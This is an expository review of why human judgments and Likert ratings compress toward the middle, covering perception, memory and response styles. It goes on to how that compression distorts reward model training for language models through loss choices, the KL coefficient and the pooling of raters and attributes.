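Errors of memory can also pull judgments toward the middle. In an experiment by Akrami and colleagues (2018), rats heard two sounds a few seconds apart and indicated which was louder. Silencing a brain region called the posterior parietal cortex weakened both the pull toward the middle and the influence of sounds from recent trials, but left memory for the current sound intact.

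Boboeva, Pezzotta and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying network model links recency and central tendency biases in working memory*, built a model in which the influence of earlier sounds produces the pull toward the middle. One simulated network of neurons holds the first sound until the second arrives. Another reacts more slowly and often still holds a sound from an earlier trial. The slower network's activity feeds into the first network and sometimes replaces the sound held there. Neither network stores the average of the set of sounds, and in simulations the remembered sound matched the average no more often than expected by chance.

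The average appears only when a researcher pools many trials. If a random item from the set replaces the remembered one with probability ε, then

average memory = (1 − ε) × true value + ε × mean of the set

With ε = 0.2, this line matches the Bayesian judge's with λ = 0.8, and an item worth 60 averages 56 for both judges. But the Bayesian judge's estimates cluster around 56, while the other judge remembers exactly 60 four times out of five and an unrelated value otherwise. The replacements make this judge less accurate, adding 0.2 × 200 = 40 to the mean squared error, because the squared difference between two random items from the set averages 200.

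To compare the two accounts, Boboeva and colleagues had 34 people judge which of two sounds was louder. In one condition, most of the sounds were either quiet or loud. A Bayesian judge who knows this expects extreme sounds and should judge them well. But if memories get replaced, people should make more errors when the first sound is very loud, because almost any replacement will be quieter than the second sound and reverse the answer. People's errors still increased toward the extremes, and the replacement model fitted their answers better than the Bayesian one.

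The best-fitting value of ε was about 0.55, which would mean that people lost the first sound on more than half of the trials. That seems too high. The researchers' simple model doesn't account for sounds that are hard to tell apart, so ε probably includes ordinary mishearing as well.

The two accounts may also be more alike than they seem. Boboeva and colleagues suggest that a brain could approximate Bayesian inference by drawing on single past items, without storing the whole distribution. Other circuits could perform the inference more directly. *Uncertainty estimation with prediction-error circuits* simulates one that weighs each input against a prediction, and its output moves toward the mean more strongly when the input is more variable.

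### The influence of the previous item

Psychologists call the influence of recent items on the current judgment *serial dependence*. A Bayesian judge with a fixed prior shows none, but one who uses the last estimate as the new prior shows a lot. If this second judge gives each new signal a weight of 0.8, the previous signal has a weight of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the current estimate.

Real people fall in between. In *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases*, Glasauer and Shi (2022) analysed data from 14 people who each reproduced 400 durations. When the previous duration was 100 milliseconds longer, the current reproduction was about 11 milliseconds longer on average, roughly half of what constant updating would predict. Two experiments on reproducing distances and turns gave similar figures.

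Glasauer and Shi propose that people expect items to come from a distribution whose mean drifts over time. The more drift people expect, the more they rely on the latest items rather than the overall mean. This model was the best of three for eight participants, and a fixed prior was enough for the other six.

Outside the laboratory, it is sensible to expect values to drift gradually, since today's temperature is a good guide to tomorrow's. That expectation wastes information in an experiment where items appear in random order. If the judge with a noise SD of 5 put a weight of 0.2 on the previous item's true value instead of on the mean, the mean squared error would be 16 + 0.04 × 200 = 24, only slightly below the 25 for the raw signal.

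### Compression on the very first trial

A pull that is present from the first trial cannot come from earlier items or a learned average. Researchers have found such a pull in tasks where people mark on a line how many dots they see. People place large numbers too far to the left. Some researchers thought this was because people represent numbers on a logarithmic scale, while others attributed it to serial dependence, the influence of earlier trials. Kim and Opfer (2018) showed that the distortion is strongest on the first trial.

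Cicchini, Anobile and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding*, offer a Bayesian explanation in which the prior comes from the line itself. They illustrate it with a line that runs up to 30 and a prior with a mean of 15 and an SD of 9. The noise variance is four times the number of dots, so larger numbers are harder to judge:

| Number of dots | Noise variance | Weight on the prior | Average position on the line |
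|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 24 / (24 + 81) = 0.23 | 8.1 |
| 24 | 96 | 96 / (96 + 81) = 0.54 | 19.1 |

The numbers 6 and 24 are both 9 away from the middle, 15, but the estimate of 24 moves toward it by 4.9 and the estimate of 6 by only 2.1. The resulting curve looks almost exactly like a logarithm.

Seventy-eight adults each placed nine clouds of dots. Their first placements were the most compressed and the most scattered, and the curve straightened as they became more precise. A fixed logarithmic code doesn't explain why compression and scatter would change together.

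A second experiment provides even stronger evidence. Ninety other people placed coloured patches on a line from peach to yellowish green. Adding visual noise toward the green end produced a curve like the one for numbers, while adding it toward the peach end flipped the curve over. A logarithm built into colour vision could not cause that flip, although the result applies to numbers only by analogy.

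On the first trial, people had seen only the line and the examples at its two ends, so the pull was toward the middle of the response scale. Uncertainty seems to have caused it, rather than dislike of the extremes. Someone who knows little about the items can reasonably use the scale as a hint about what to expect, so ratings near the midpoint aren't always evidence of a response style.

### Perception, memory or response?

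To reproduce an interval, a person has to perceive it, remember it and then act, and the pull toward the middle could arise at any of these stages. People can compare two intervals without reproducing either, but the comparison won't reveal a distortion that affects both equally. *Temporal Context affects interval timing at the perceptual level* (Zimmermann and Cicchini, 2020) avoids this problem by making only one of the intervals hard to judge.

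Two brief flashes of a bar marked each interval. In the difficult version, the first bar appeared on top of a full-screen mask. Observers compared this interval with a clear one, and the researchers used the comparisons to work out how long it had seemed. In separate sessions, the test intervals lasted 33 to 117 milliseconds or 117 to 200 milliseconds. Without the mask, the slopes of perceived against true duration were 0.95 for the short set and 0.75 for the long one. With the mask, they were 0.10 and 0.22, so in the short set an interval 84 milliseconds longer seemed only about 8 milliseconds longer.

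The effect did not carry over from vision to hearing. The same interval between two beeps seemed equally long whether the visual intervals in the session were short or long. A general habit of giving middling answers should have affected judgments in both senses.

Zimmermann and Cicchini conclude that the pull changes how long an interval appears to last. But their evidence comes from only four or five observers per condition, and comparing intervals still involves a decision. They showed that observers weren't just judging each clear interval against the average clear one, but an observer who could barely judge the masked interval might have relied on its usual length when choosing an answer.

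In other experiments, the way people respond affects which average their answers move toward. Roach and colleagues mixed sights and sounds that typically lasted different lengths of time. People's answers moved toward a common average when they reproduced all the durations with the same movement, but toward separate averages when they used a different movement for each sense. After four or more practice sessions, people developed separate averages even with a single movement.

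The type of response people gave to the previous item seems to affect that item's influence on the next judgment more than it affects the pull toward the middle. Wu, Serçe and Shi (2026), in *Serial dependence in time perception requires consistent motor responses*, showed 24 people patterns lasting 0.5 to 2 seconds. After each pattern ended, a cue told them whether to reproduce its duration or classify it as shorter or longer than one second. The net influence of the previous duration on a reproduction was 0.038 after another reproduction and 0.001 after a classification. The coefficient for the pull toward the middle hardly changed (−0.421 and −0.409, where more negative means a stronger pull).

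This makes it unlikely that the previous trial alone creates the pull toward the middle. Replacement by older memories could still contribute. In one version of Boboeva and colleagues' network, the influence of the previous trial disappeared but a strong pull toward the middle remained.

In brain recordings, too, the pull toward the previous item appears late. In Shan, Hajonides and Myers (2025), *Attractive serial dependence arises during decision-making*, 20 people memorized the tilt of a striped pattern. Their brain activity showed a shift toward the previous trial's tilt only in the last two seconds before they finished responding. Earlier work by the same group found a shift away from the previous tilt while people were first taking in the pattern. But tilts go round in a circle and have no middle, so these recordings can't show when a pull toward the average begins.

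Together, these experiments suggest that judgments can start moving toward the middle before people choose a response, and that responses then help determine which average people rely on.

### What training can change

If ratings bunch together because of a response habit, instructions and practice may fix the problem. Shrinkage is harder to fix because it returns whenever the judge is unsure. In Roach and colleagues' experiment, practice changed which average people moved toward but didn't stop them moving toward one. Feedback on accuracy may even encourage shrinkage, since shrinkage lowers the average error. *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing* (Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar, 2012) starts from earlier findings that people adapt to the range of intervals in a task in this way.

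Telling a judge to use more of the scale can reduce compression without reducing the noise that causes it. The judge with λ = 0.8 could follow this instruction by multiplying each estimate's distance from 40 by 1.25. The slope would become 1, but each estimate would equal the raw signal again and the mean squared error would go back up to 25. A better look that halves the noise would raise the slope to 0.94 and cut the error to 5.9.

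Stretching the scale also can't undo shrinkage that differs between items. Suppose one item is hard to judge, with a noise SD of 10 and a signal of 60, and another is easy to judge, with a noise SD of 2.5 and a signal of 55. The judge estimates the hard one at 50 and the easy one at about 54. If the signals happen to be accurate, the better item gets the lower rating, and no amount of stretching will change that order.

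## How do people use Likert scales?

A Likert scale offers only a few answers and has a hard limit at each end. Both features can compress ratings even when the rater has a fair idea of an item's quality. *Capturing Richer Information* (2020) notes that the name strictly refers to combined answers to several questions, but many researchers also use it for a single question.

### Doubt near the end of a scale

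The philosopher Igor Douven proposed in 2018 that a respondent has a probability in mind for each category and must condense these probabilities into one answer. *Pitch accent speakers exhibit speech-to-song transformation accompanied by reduced musicality ratings* summarizes the argument that an extreme answer requires strong evidence and that a middling answer can therefore be a reasonable response to an ambiguous item.

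Errors at the ends of a scale can only point inward, and so can this kind of doubt. For example, suppose a respondent thinks 5 is the most likely category and each category below it is half as likely as the one above. The probabilities of categories 1 to 5 are then 1/31, 2/31, 4/31, 8/31 and 16/31, and their mean is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 4 + 4 × 8 + 5 × 16) / 31 = 4.16

The table compares this respondent with a surer one, for whom each step away from the most likely category divides the probability by four.

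| Most likely category | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, surer respondent | 1.33 | 2.11 | 3 | 3.89 | 4.67 |
| Mean, less sure respondent | 1.84 | 2.37 | 3 | 3.63 | 4.16 |
| Less sure respondent's answer, rounded | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If both respondents round their means to the nearest category, the surer one still uses the whole scale, while the less sure one never answers 1 or 5. This pull toward the middle doesn't depend on memory of other items, so it should stay the same when the mix of items changes.

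The explanation works only if people report something close to the mean. The mean minimizes the expected squared error, but a respondent who wants the best chance of being exactly right should report the most likely category, which is 5 in the example. The median is also 5, because that category has slightly more than half the probability.

Douven's account also makes the answer 3 ambiguous. A respondent who is certain that an item is average will choose 3, and so will one who considers all five categories equally likely.

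### Judging bodies from 1 to 7

Compression like that in perceptual experiments also appears on a 1–7 scale. In *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation*, Alexi, Cleary and colleagues (2018) showed 103 female students photographs of women's bodies for a quarter of a second each. The students clicked on an unmarked line to show how large each body looked, and the researchers scored the clicks from 1.0 to 7.0. Other people had sorted the photographs into seven categories, from very thin to very overweight. The average score rose by only 0.68 per category, which puts the thinnest bodies near 2 and the heaviest near 6.

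Clicking on a line seems to give similar results to choosing a category. *Capturing Richer Information* reports that answers on such lines are comparable to Likert answers. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, asked about life satisfaction in both ways and got nearly identical regression coefficients.

Sensible shrinkage under uncertainty can't explain this much compression. The standard deviation of a student's scores within a category averaged only 0.35. A Bayesian judge would have a slope of 0.68 only if their impressions were much noisier, and their repeated estimates would then have a standard deviation of about 0.93. Alexi and colleagues calculate that an ideal judge as precise as the students would have a slope of about 0.98. They also found no significant relationship between a student's precision and the amount of compression. They suggest the students may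 have been reluctant to use the whole line.

Some of the compression may also have been correct. The reference points were photographs of a severely underweight woman and a severely overweight woman, placed one unit beyond either end of the line. The researchers didn't know the weights of any of the women photographed, so they couldn't say where each category belonged between these two. If each reference body was almost three category steps more extreme than the nearest category, a slope of 0.68 would be accurate. However, an earlier study by Cornelissen and colleagues, which used bodies of known weight and a different method, found a similar slope of 0.72.

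### Midpoint and extreme response styles

Some people prefer the middle category whatever the question, and others prefer the two ends. *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* (Schoenmakers, Bolsinova and Tijmstra, 2025) reports that researchers have linked a preference for the middle to evasiveness, indecision and indifference. These response styles can also create false findings. In one study the paper cites, women used the ends of the scale more than men did, which produced a spurious relationship between gender and leadership style.

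A simple way to measure a response style is to count how often someone chooses the middle or the ends of the scale across many unrelated questions. *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* (Alarcon and Lee, 2022) uses a more elaborate method that treats each answer as a series of decisions. On a 5-point scale, the respondent first decides whether to take a side, then whether to agree or disagree, and finally whether to do so strongly.

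Suppose two people have the same opinions, but one is bolder than the other in answering on a five-point scale. When they take a side, both agree with one statement 80% of the time and with another 20% of the time. The bold person chooses the midpoint 10% of the time and gives a strong answer in 60% of the remaining cases. The reserved person chooses the midpoint 40% of the time and gives a strong answer in 10% of the remaining cases. The bold person's average answers to the two statements are 3.86 and 2.14, a difference of about 1.7. The reserved person's are 3.40 and 2.60, a difference of only about 0.8.

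Schoenmakers and colleagues object that such decision trees treat the midpoint as a refusal to answer, although a respondent may choose it because it describes their view. They use a model that gives each category a score for opinion and another for style:

P(category k) ∝ exp(a_k × opinion + b_k × style + c_k)

For categories 1 to 5, the opinion scores a are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the style scores b are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. With the constants c from their simulation (−2, −1, 0, −1 and −2), a person whose opinion is 0, exactly in the middle, answers as follows:

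| Style | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, prefers the midpoint | 1% | 10% | 76% | 10% | 1% |
| 0, no style | 7% | 18% | 50% | 18% | 7% |
| +1, prefers the extremes | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

This version puts the two styles at opposite ends of one dimension, so anyone who likes the extremes must avoid the middle. Another version measures them separately, which allows for someone who uses 1, 3 and 5 but avoids 2 and 4.

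Schoenmakers and colleagues simulated 250 to 1,000 people answering 10 or 20 questions, and tested whether two standard statistical criteria, the AIC and the BIC, could identify which version had produced the answers. Both criteria reward a good fit and penalize extra parameters. They worked well when the styles were strong and there were enough people and questions. The BIC was better for identifying data with no style present, and the AIC was better for detecting more than one style dimension. The simulation shows when data can distinguish the two versions, but not which one describes real people better.

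It is less clear how stable these styles are. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite evidence that people use scales similarly across different topics, though this doesn't show that their habits last for years. Schoenmakers and colleagues cite studies in which extreme responding changed with the answer format, the spacing of the options, and whether the options ran across or down the page. So a style measured on one questionnaire may not carry over to another.

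Carelessness can look like a response style. A person who gives every item a 4 has a compression slope of 0. Someone who answers at random on a 5-point scale also has a slope of 0, with an average of 3. If 10% of the answers in a dataset are random, the overall slope falls by 10%, even if the rest are perfect. Alarcon and Lee found only a modest overall relationship between careless answering and response styles, which suggests checks for carelessness will miss many people with a strong style.

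### Raters who stretch the scale

Not everyone compresses their ratings. Listeners in Cooper and Yamagishi's speech-rating experiment spread their answers out when the weaker systems were missing. Cavaillé, Chen and Van Der Straeten (2018) argue in *Towards a General Theory of Survey Response* that people may have reasons to overstate their views on Likert scales in political surveys.

An average can hide these differences. If half of the raters have a slope of 0.7 and the other half a slope of 1.3, the average slope is 1 and the group looks unbiased. Each item's average is then about right if every rater scores every item. But if each item goes to just one or two raters, its score depends heavily on who they are.

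### The steps between categories

*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018) surveyed all the articles mentioning "Likert" in three psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data, which have an order but no fixed distances, treated the steps between categories as equal. According to the paper, this can lead researchers to find effects that don't exist and miss ones that do.

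Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to place sliders along a line to show how far apart they had meant the numbers to be. The researchers scored each person's spacing from 0, if all the gaps were equal, to 1, if a single gap took up the whole range. The average score was 0.17, and about 36% of participants said they had meant all the gaps to be equal.

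Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, but the steps can still be quite uneven. On an 11-point scale, a score of 0.17 means that the gaps have a standard deviation of about half an average gap. Randomly placed sliders would score about 0.3. Some of the unevenness may come from people placing the sliders carelessly, although most of the other methods gave only slightly lower scores. In one of those methods, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units.

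Even modestly uneven spacing between categories can reverse a comparison. Suppose raters score two AI models' answers from 1 to 5. Half of model A's answers get a 2 and half get a 5, for an average of 3.5. Model B gets a 3 for 60% of its answers and a 4 for the rest, for an average of 3.4. If the five categories are really worth 1, 2, 3.5, 4.5 and 5, A's average is still 3.5 but B's becomes 3.9. This spacing scores about 0.20 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, so it isn't extreme.

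If one model had a larger share of its ratings above every cut-off, from "above 1" to "above 4", it would rank higher under any spacing of the scale points. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance, and it is a central idea in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022). Neither model dominates in the example, because B has more ratings above 2 but A has more above 4.

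Kaiser and Lepinteur tested how often such reversals could affect real research by reproducing 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Plausible spacings between response options could reverse the sign of about 25% of the estimates, but they could reverse almost none of the papers' main estimates that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Ratios, such as the extra income that would make up for losing a job, depended much more heavily on the assumed spacing.

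### Averages near the ends

In *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) similarly concluded that average ratings of individual items are usually good enough for ranking the items but distort the distances between them. They reanalysed 81,199 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of how similar two written characters look. Their model places each pair of characters on a hidden line of similarity and estimates the six thresholds at which people switch from one category to the next: 0.02, 0.84, 1.53, 2.08, 2.87 and 4.33. Category 6 therefore covers 1.46 units of the line, while category 4 covers only 0.55.

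If people's impressions of a pair vary around its position with a standard deviation of 1, the average rating is 1 plus the chances of exceeding each of the six thresholds:

| Position on the hidden line | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 1.02 | 1.19 | 1.78 | 2.87 | 4.20 | 5.38 | 6.21 | 6.73 |

The averages are in the right order but unevenly spaced. Moving one unit along the line raises the average by 1.33 between positions 1 and 2, 0.52 between 4 and 5, and 0.17 between −2 and −1. The smaller increases come mostly from the limits of the scale. They can occur even when people don't avoid the end categories, and people favoured those categories in this dataset.

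Near the ends of the scale, even consistent ratings contain little information. When Taylor and colleagues randomly split the data in half, the average ratings of the least similar pairs agreed very well between the halves, better than the model's estimates did. They argue this consistency is an illusion, because nearly everyone had answered 1. For instance, everyone gave the pair "o" and "j" a 1, which many different positions on the line could have produced.

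Averages can also put items in the wrong order if people disagree more about some items than about others. Suppose a 5-point scale has thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. An item at 5.0 on the hidden line averages 4.84 if people's impressions of it have a standard deviation of 0.5. A better but more divisive item, at 5.5 with a standard deviation of 2, averages only 4.44. Every impression above 4.5 becomes a 5, so the very high ones can't fully offset the low ones.

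### Reading a distribution of ratings

Datasets of human feedback on AI outputs usually lack the independent measure of quality needed to find the compression slope. If errors are unrelated to quality and the limits of the scale play little part, then

variance of ratings = slope² × variance of quality + variance of errors

In *Information loss and bias in likert survey responses*, 129,880 answers on a 5-point scale have a mean of about 3 and a standard deviation of about 1. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, this spread could arise equally well in two ways. Answers could rise by 1 point per unit of item quality, with quality having a standard deviation of 0.8, or by 0.5 points per unit, with quality having a standard deviation of 1.6.

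The mean is just as ambiguous. If AI answers average 4 out of 5, they may be good, the raters may be lenient, or the people who collected the answers may have removed the bad ones.

Ratings of individual items can show whether people agree, which the pooled distribution can hide. Taylor and colleagues discuss ratings of words on a scale from 1 (very masculine) to 7 (very feminine). Both "name" and "bridegroom" average about 4, but people agree that "name" is neutral and disagree about "bridegroom". Similarly, in feedback on AI outputs, an average of 3 on a 5-point scale could mean that everyone finds an answer mediocre or that half the raters love it and half hate it.

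Comparing raters can also help if they score the same items or random samples from the same set. Then, if one rater's average is a point lower or one rater never uses 1 or 5, the items are unlikely to be the reason. But the comparison only shows how raters differ, so it can miss compression that they all share.

Researchers could measure the slope itself by having people rate versions of a good answer with one, two, three or four factual errors of similar seriousness. If ratings fall steeply after the first error and hardly at all after the third, raters are either using the lower part of the scale less finely or consider an answer with three errors nearly worthless. Asking them to choose the better of the answers with three and four errors could show whether they still notice the difference.

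## What happens when compressed ratings become reward model targets?

If every rater compresses every kind of item by the same amount, the rankings stay the same, and developers can offset the lost spread by changing one training setting. Compression does more harm when it differs between raters, attributes or parts of the scale.

### From ratings to targets

The most direct way to use ratings is to train the reward model by regression, so that it predicts each score with the smallest squared error. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) trained models this way on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people scored on 5-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The prediction with the lowest squared error is a response's average rating, so if the raters have a slope of 0.68, a perfectly trained reward model will too. A weaker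 reward model will compress the ratings further, because it shrinks its predictions toward the mean as an unsure judge does.

Developers can instead compare the scores of two responses, treat the response with the higher score as the winner and train a Bradley–Terry model on the result. Only the order of the scores matters, so a uniform slope would not affect training if raters could give any number. But raters use whole numbers, so compression creates ties. Without compression, responses worth 3.2 and 3.9 would be rounded to 3 and 4. A rater with a slope of 0.5 around 3 sees them as 3.1 and 3.45, and gives both a 3.

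Wang and colleagues report that pairs converted from scores worked comparatively poorly in early experiments. They had also asked annotators to choose directly between the two responses, without allowing ties. Annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Converting the scores to pairs would have lost these preferences.

Annotators can also say how much better the preferred response is. Let d be the preferred response's reward minus the other's, and let σ(d) be the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice. The ordinary loss is −log σ(d), using natural logarithms. Developers have adapted it to graded preferences in three ways:

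margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

weighted loss = −m × log σ(d)

soft-label loss = −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d)

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) introduced the margin, and Wang and colleagues introduced the weight. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares both with soft labels, which it credits to Gunter and colleagues. The table shows typical values. Llama 2's annotators chose from four grades, and HelpSteer2's chose from three.

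| Grade | Margin m | Weight m | Soft label p | Gap d with the lowest soft-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly or much better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | none | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The margin loss treats the grades as equal steps in units of reward. If the rewards for a "significantly better" pair already differ by 3, the loss pushes them apart as strongly as it would push apart two equal rewards with no margin. The Llama 2 paper also tested margins a third as large, so the size of the steps was a guess.

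The weighted loss doesn't set a target reward gap for a single comparison. A weight of 3 has the same effect as training on that comparison three times. The weights determine a gap only when judgments conflict. Suppose one annotator rates A much better than B (weight 3) and another rates B slightly better than A (weight 1). The total loss is lowest when A's predicted chance of winning is 3/4, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10. If the first annotator compresses "much better" to "better" (weight 2), the chance falls to 2/3 and the gap to 0.69.

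The soft-label loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, so the target reward gap for each grade is d = log(p / (1 − p)). Equal steps in p therefore produce unequal steps in this gap, which grows by 0.48 between the two weakest grades and by 1.21 between the two strongest.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) justify soft labels with one assumption, that the average label equals the share of people who would prefer the response. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer it. Compression breaks this assumption. Suppose annotators move every probability halfway toward 0.5. A true 0.95 becomes 0.725, and the reward gap (the log-odds of the label) falls from 2.94 to 0.97. A true 0.65 becomes 0.575, and the gap falls from 0.62 to 0.30. Compressing the labels uniformly therefore shrinks the larger reward gap by two thirds and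 the smaller one by about half.

Experiments have not clearly shown which of the three losses works best. On Llama 2's helpfulness test set, the reward model picked the preferred response 62.5% of the time without a margin, 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known winners, Wang and colleagues' models scored 91.5 with the ordinary loss, 91.5 with margins, 92.7 with weights and 93.0 with regression on helpfulness alone. Afsharrad and colleagues also used RewardBench, testing three language models trained on two datasets. Of the three losses, weights did best in three of the six combinations, soft labels in two and margins in one. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that soft labels did not help a reward model tell similar responses apart, while margins helped slightly.

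None of these comparisons varied how much annotators compressed their ratings, so they don't show which loss handles compression best. Afsharrad and colleagues object to all three because developers pick the numbers by hand. They prefer to learn the boundaries between grades from the data. Some developers discard the grades instead. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected four grades for Llama 3 but merged the top two and dropped every pair with a weaker grade.

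### One slope for everything

Suppose the reward is r = c + s × q, where q is the response's quality and s is positive. A better response always gets a higher reward, so the ranking of responses stays the same, but s changes how much weight the reward has relative to the other term in the training objective.

That other term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the standard objective, which for a single prompt is

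average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives response y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of the same response. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses from the model in training. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

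To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

Substituting c + s × q for r turns exp(r / β) into exp(c / β) × exp(s × q / β). The first factor is the same for every response, so it cancels with the same factor in Z. The second equals exp(q / (β / s)), so a slope of 0.5 has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β.

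For example, take two responses of quality 3 and 4 that are equally likely under the reference model, and let β be 0.5. With a slope of 1, the better response becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, a share of 88%. With a slope of 0.5, it is only e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, a share of 73%. Lowering β to 0.25 while the slope stays at 0.5 restores the 88% share.

Developers usually choose β by trial and error, so they may correct for a uniform slope without knowing it exists. Llama 2 used a β of 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for its two larger ones, a difference as big as the effect of a slope of 0.5. It also "whitened" the reward model's scores before applying the penalty, shifting and rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Whitening removes a uniform slope altogether.

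### Pooling raters and adding attributes

Pooled ratings can put responses in the wrong order when raters have different slopes. Suppose one rater has a slope of 0.5 around 3 and another has a slope of 1. The first scores a response worth 4.5 as 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.75, and the second scores a response worth 4 as 4. A reward model trained on these pooled ratings will learn to prefer the worse response.

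If half of all raters compress like the first one and each response goes to one random rater, this pair will be ranked in the wrong order a quarter of the time, even with no noise in the ratings. With three random raters per response, the averages are in the wrong order about 6% of the time and tied about 5% of the time. The problem disappears if the same rater scores both responses, because even the first rater would score them in the right order, at 3.75 and 3.5.

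A reward model trained on many randomly assigned ratings can average over the raters and learn a slope of about 0.75 for all responses, which preserves their order. Random assignment matters because if one team rated an older model's responses and a more cautious team rated a newer model's, the reward model could learn to give lower scores to whatever distinguishes the newer responses.

Assigning raters by topic causes a milder problem. Suppose the compressing rater handles all the legal questions and the other rater handles all the coding questions. The language model only chooses among responses to the same question, and those keep their order. But the rewards for legal answers have half the slope, so the drift penalty is effectively twice as strong for them. No single β is right for both topics, and whitening all the scores together doesn't help.

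The choice of raters can matter a good deal in real data. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from two feedback datasets. This reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. However, they selected annotators for inconsistency rather than compression, and they did not train a language model on either version of the data.

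Unequal slopes also matter when developers add several attributes into one reward. Suppose correctness and coherence each count for half, and raters report coherence accurately but correctness with a slope of 0.5 around 3. A difference of one point in correctness then moves the total by 0.25, and the same difference in coherence moves it by 0.5. Coherence counts double, although nobody decided that it should:

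| | Correctness | Coherence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, true values | 5 | 3 | 4.00 |
| Response B, true values | 3 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| Response A, ratings | 4 | 3 | 3.50 |
| Response B, ratings | 3 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

Rescaling each attribute to the same spread makes the attributes count equally only in terms of their observed spread. If responses really do differ more in correctness than in coherence, rescaling will shrink a difference that should be large.

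A similar problem can arise without human raters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses rewards for code in which a response earns between 0 and 1 for its test results, or a penalty of −0.25 if it contains no code. It considers errors that rescale the test rewards but not the penalty. If the test rewards are halved, the gap between passing every test and passing none shrinks from 1 to 0.5, while the gap between passing none and submitting no code stays at 0.25. The penalty for omitting code therefore doubles relative to the reward for working code.

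Wang and colleagues avoided having to weight attributes by training on helpfulness alone, which scored slightly better on RewardBench than training on all five attributes (93.0 against 92.4). Raters who combine the attributes in their heads may not weight them correctly, but developers then have only one slope to account for.

### Good and excellent answers

So far we have assumed that the slope is constant along the scale, but it is often lower near the top, as in Taylor and colleagues' similarity ratings. Suppose responses worth 3, 4 and 5 get average ratings of 3.0, 3.9 and 4.1. Rewards that match these ratings still put the responses in the right order, but the gap between mediocre and good is 0.9, while the gap between good and excellent is only 0.2.

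If β is 0.5 and the responses start out equally likely, training on accurate ratings would make each response 7.4 times as likely as the one below it. Training on the flattened ratings would make the good response 6.0 times as likely as the mediocre one, but the excellent response only 1.5 times as likely as the good one. It would remove most of the mediocre responses but do much less to shift the model from good responses to excellent ones.

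Changing β doesn't fix this. Lowering it to 0.1 makes the excellent response 7.4 times as likely as the good one again, but also makes the good response about 8,100 times as likely as the mediocre one. The weaker penalty also leaves the language model freer to exploit any errors in the reward model.

Llama 2 shows responses becoming harder to tell apart as a model improves. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches, using newer versions of the model as they became available. The share of pairs that annotators graded "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share graded "significantly better" fell. The final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones, where guessing would score 50%. Meta attributes the change in grades to many later pairs having two equally good responses. That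 is plausible, but annotators would have given the same grades if they couldn't see the remaining differences.

Margins may make the top of the scale more crowded. Meta found that margins pushed the reward model's scores toward two extremes, and that larger margins did so more strongly. Widening the gap between good and bad responses doesn't necessarily separate the good responses from each other. Accuracy on the closest pairs was slightly lower with large margins than with small ones.

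RewardBench allows a more direct comparison between its Chat category, which pairs bad responses with good ones, and its Chat-Hard category, which pairs good responses with great ones. The best model that Wang and colleagues built scored 97.5 on Chat and 85.7 on Chat-Hard. This fits the idea that reward models are less accurate when comparing high-quality responses, but much of the drop could come from Chat-Hard's adversarial examples and from its use of some answers supplied by GPT-4 rather than a person.

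### Low reward variance slows learning

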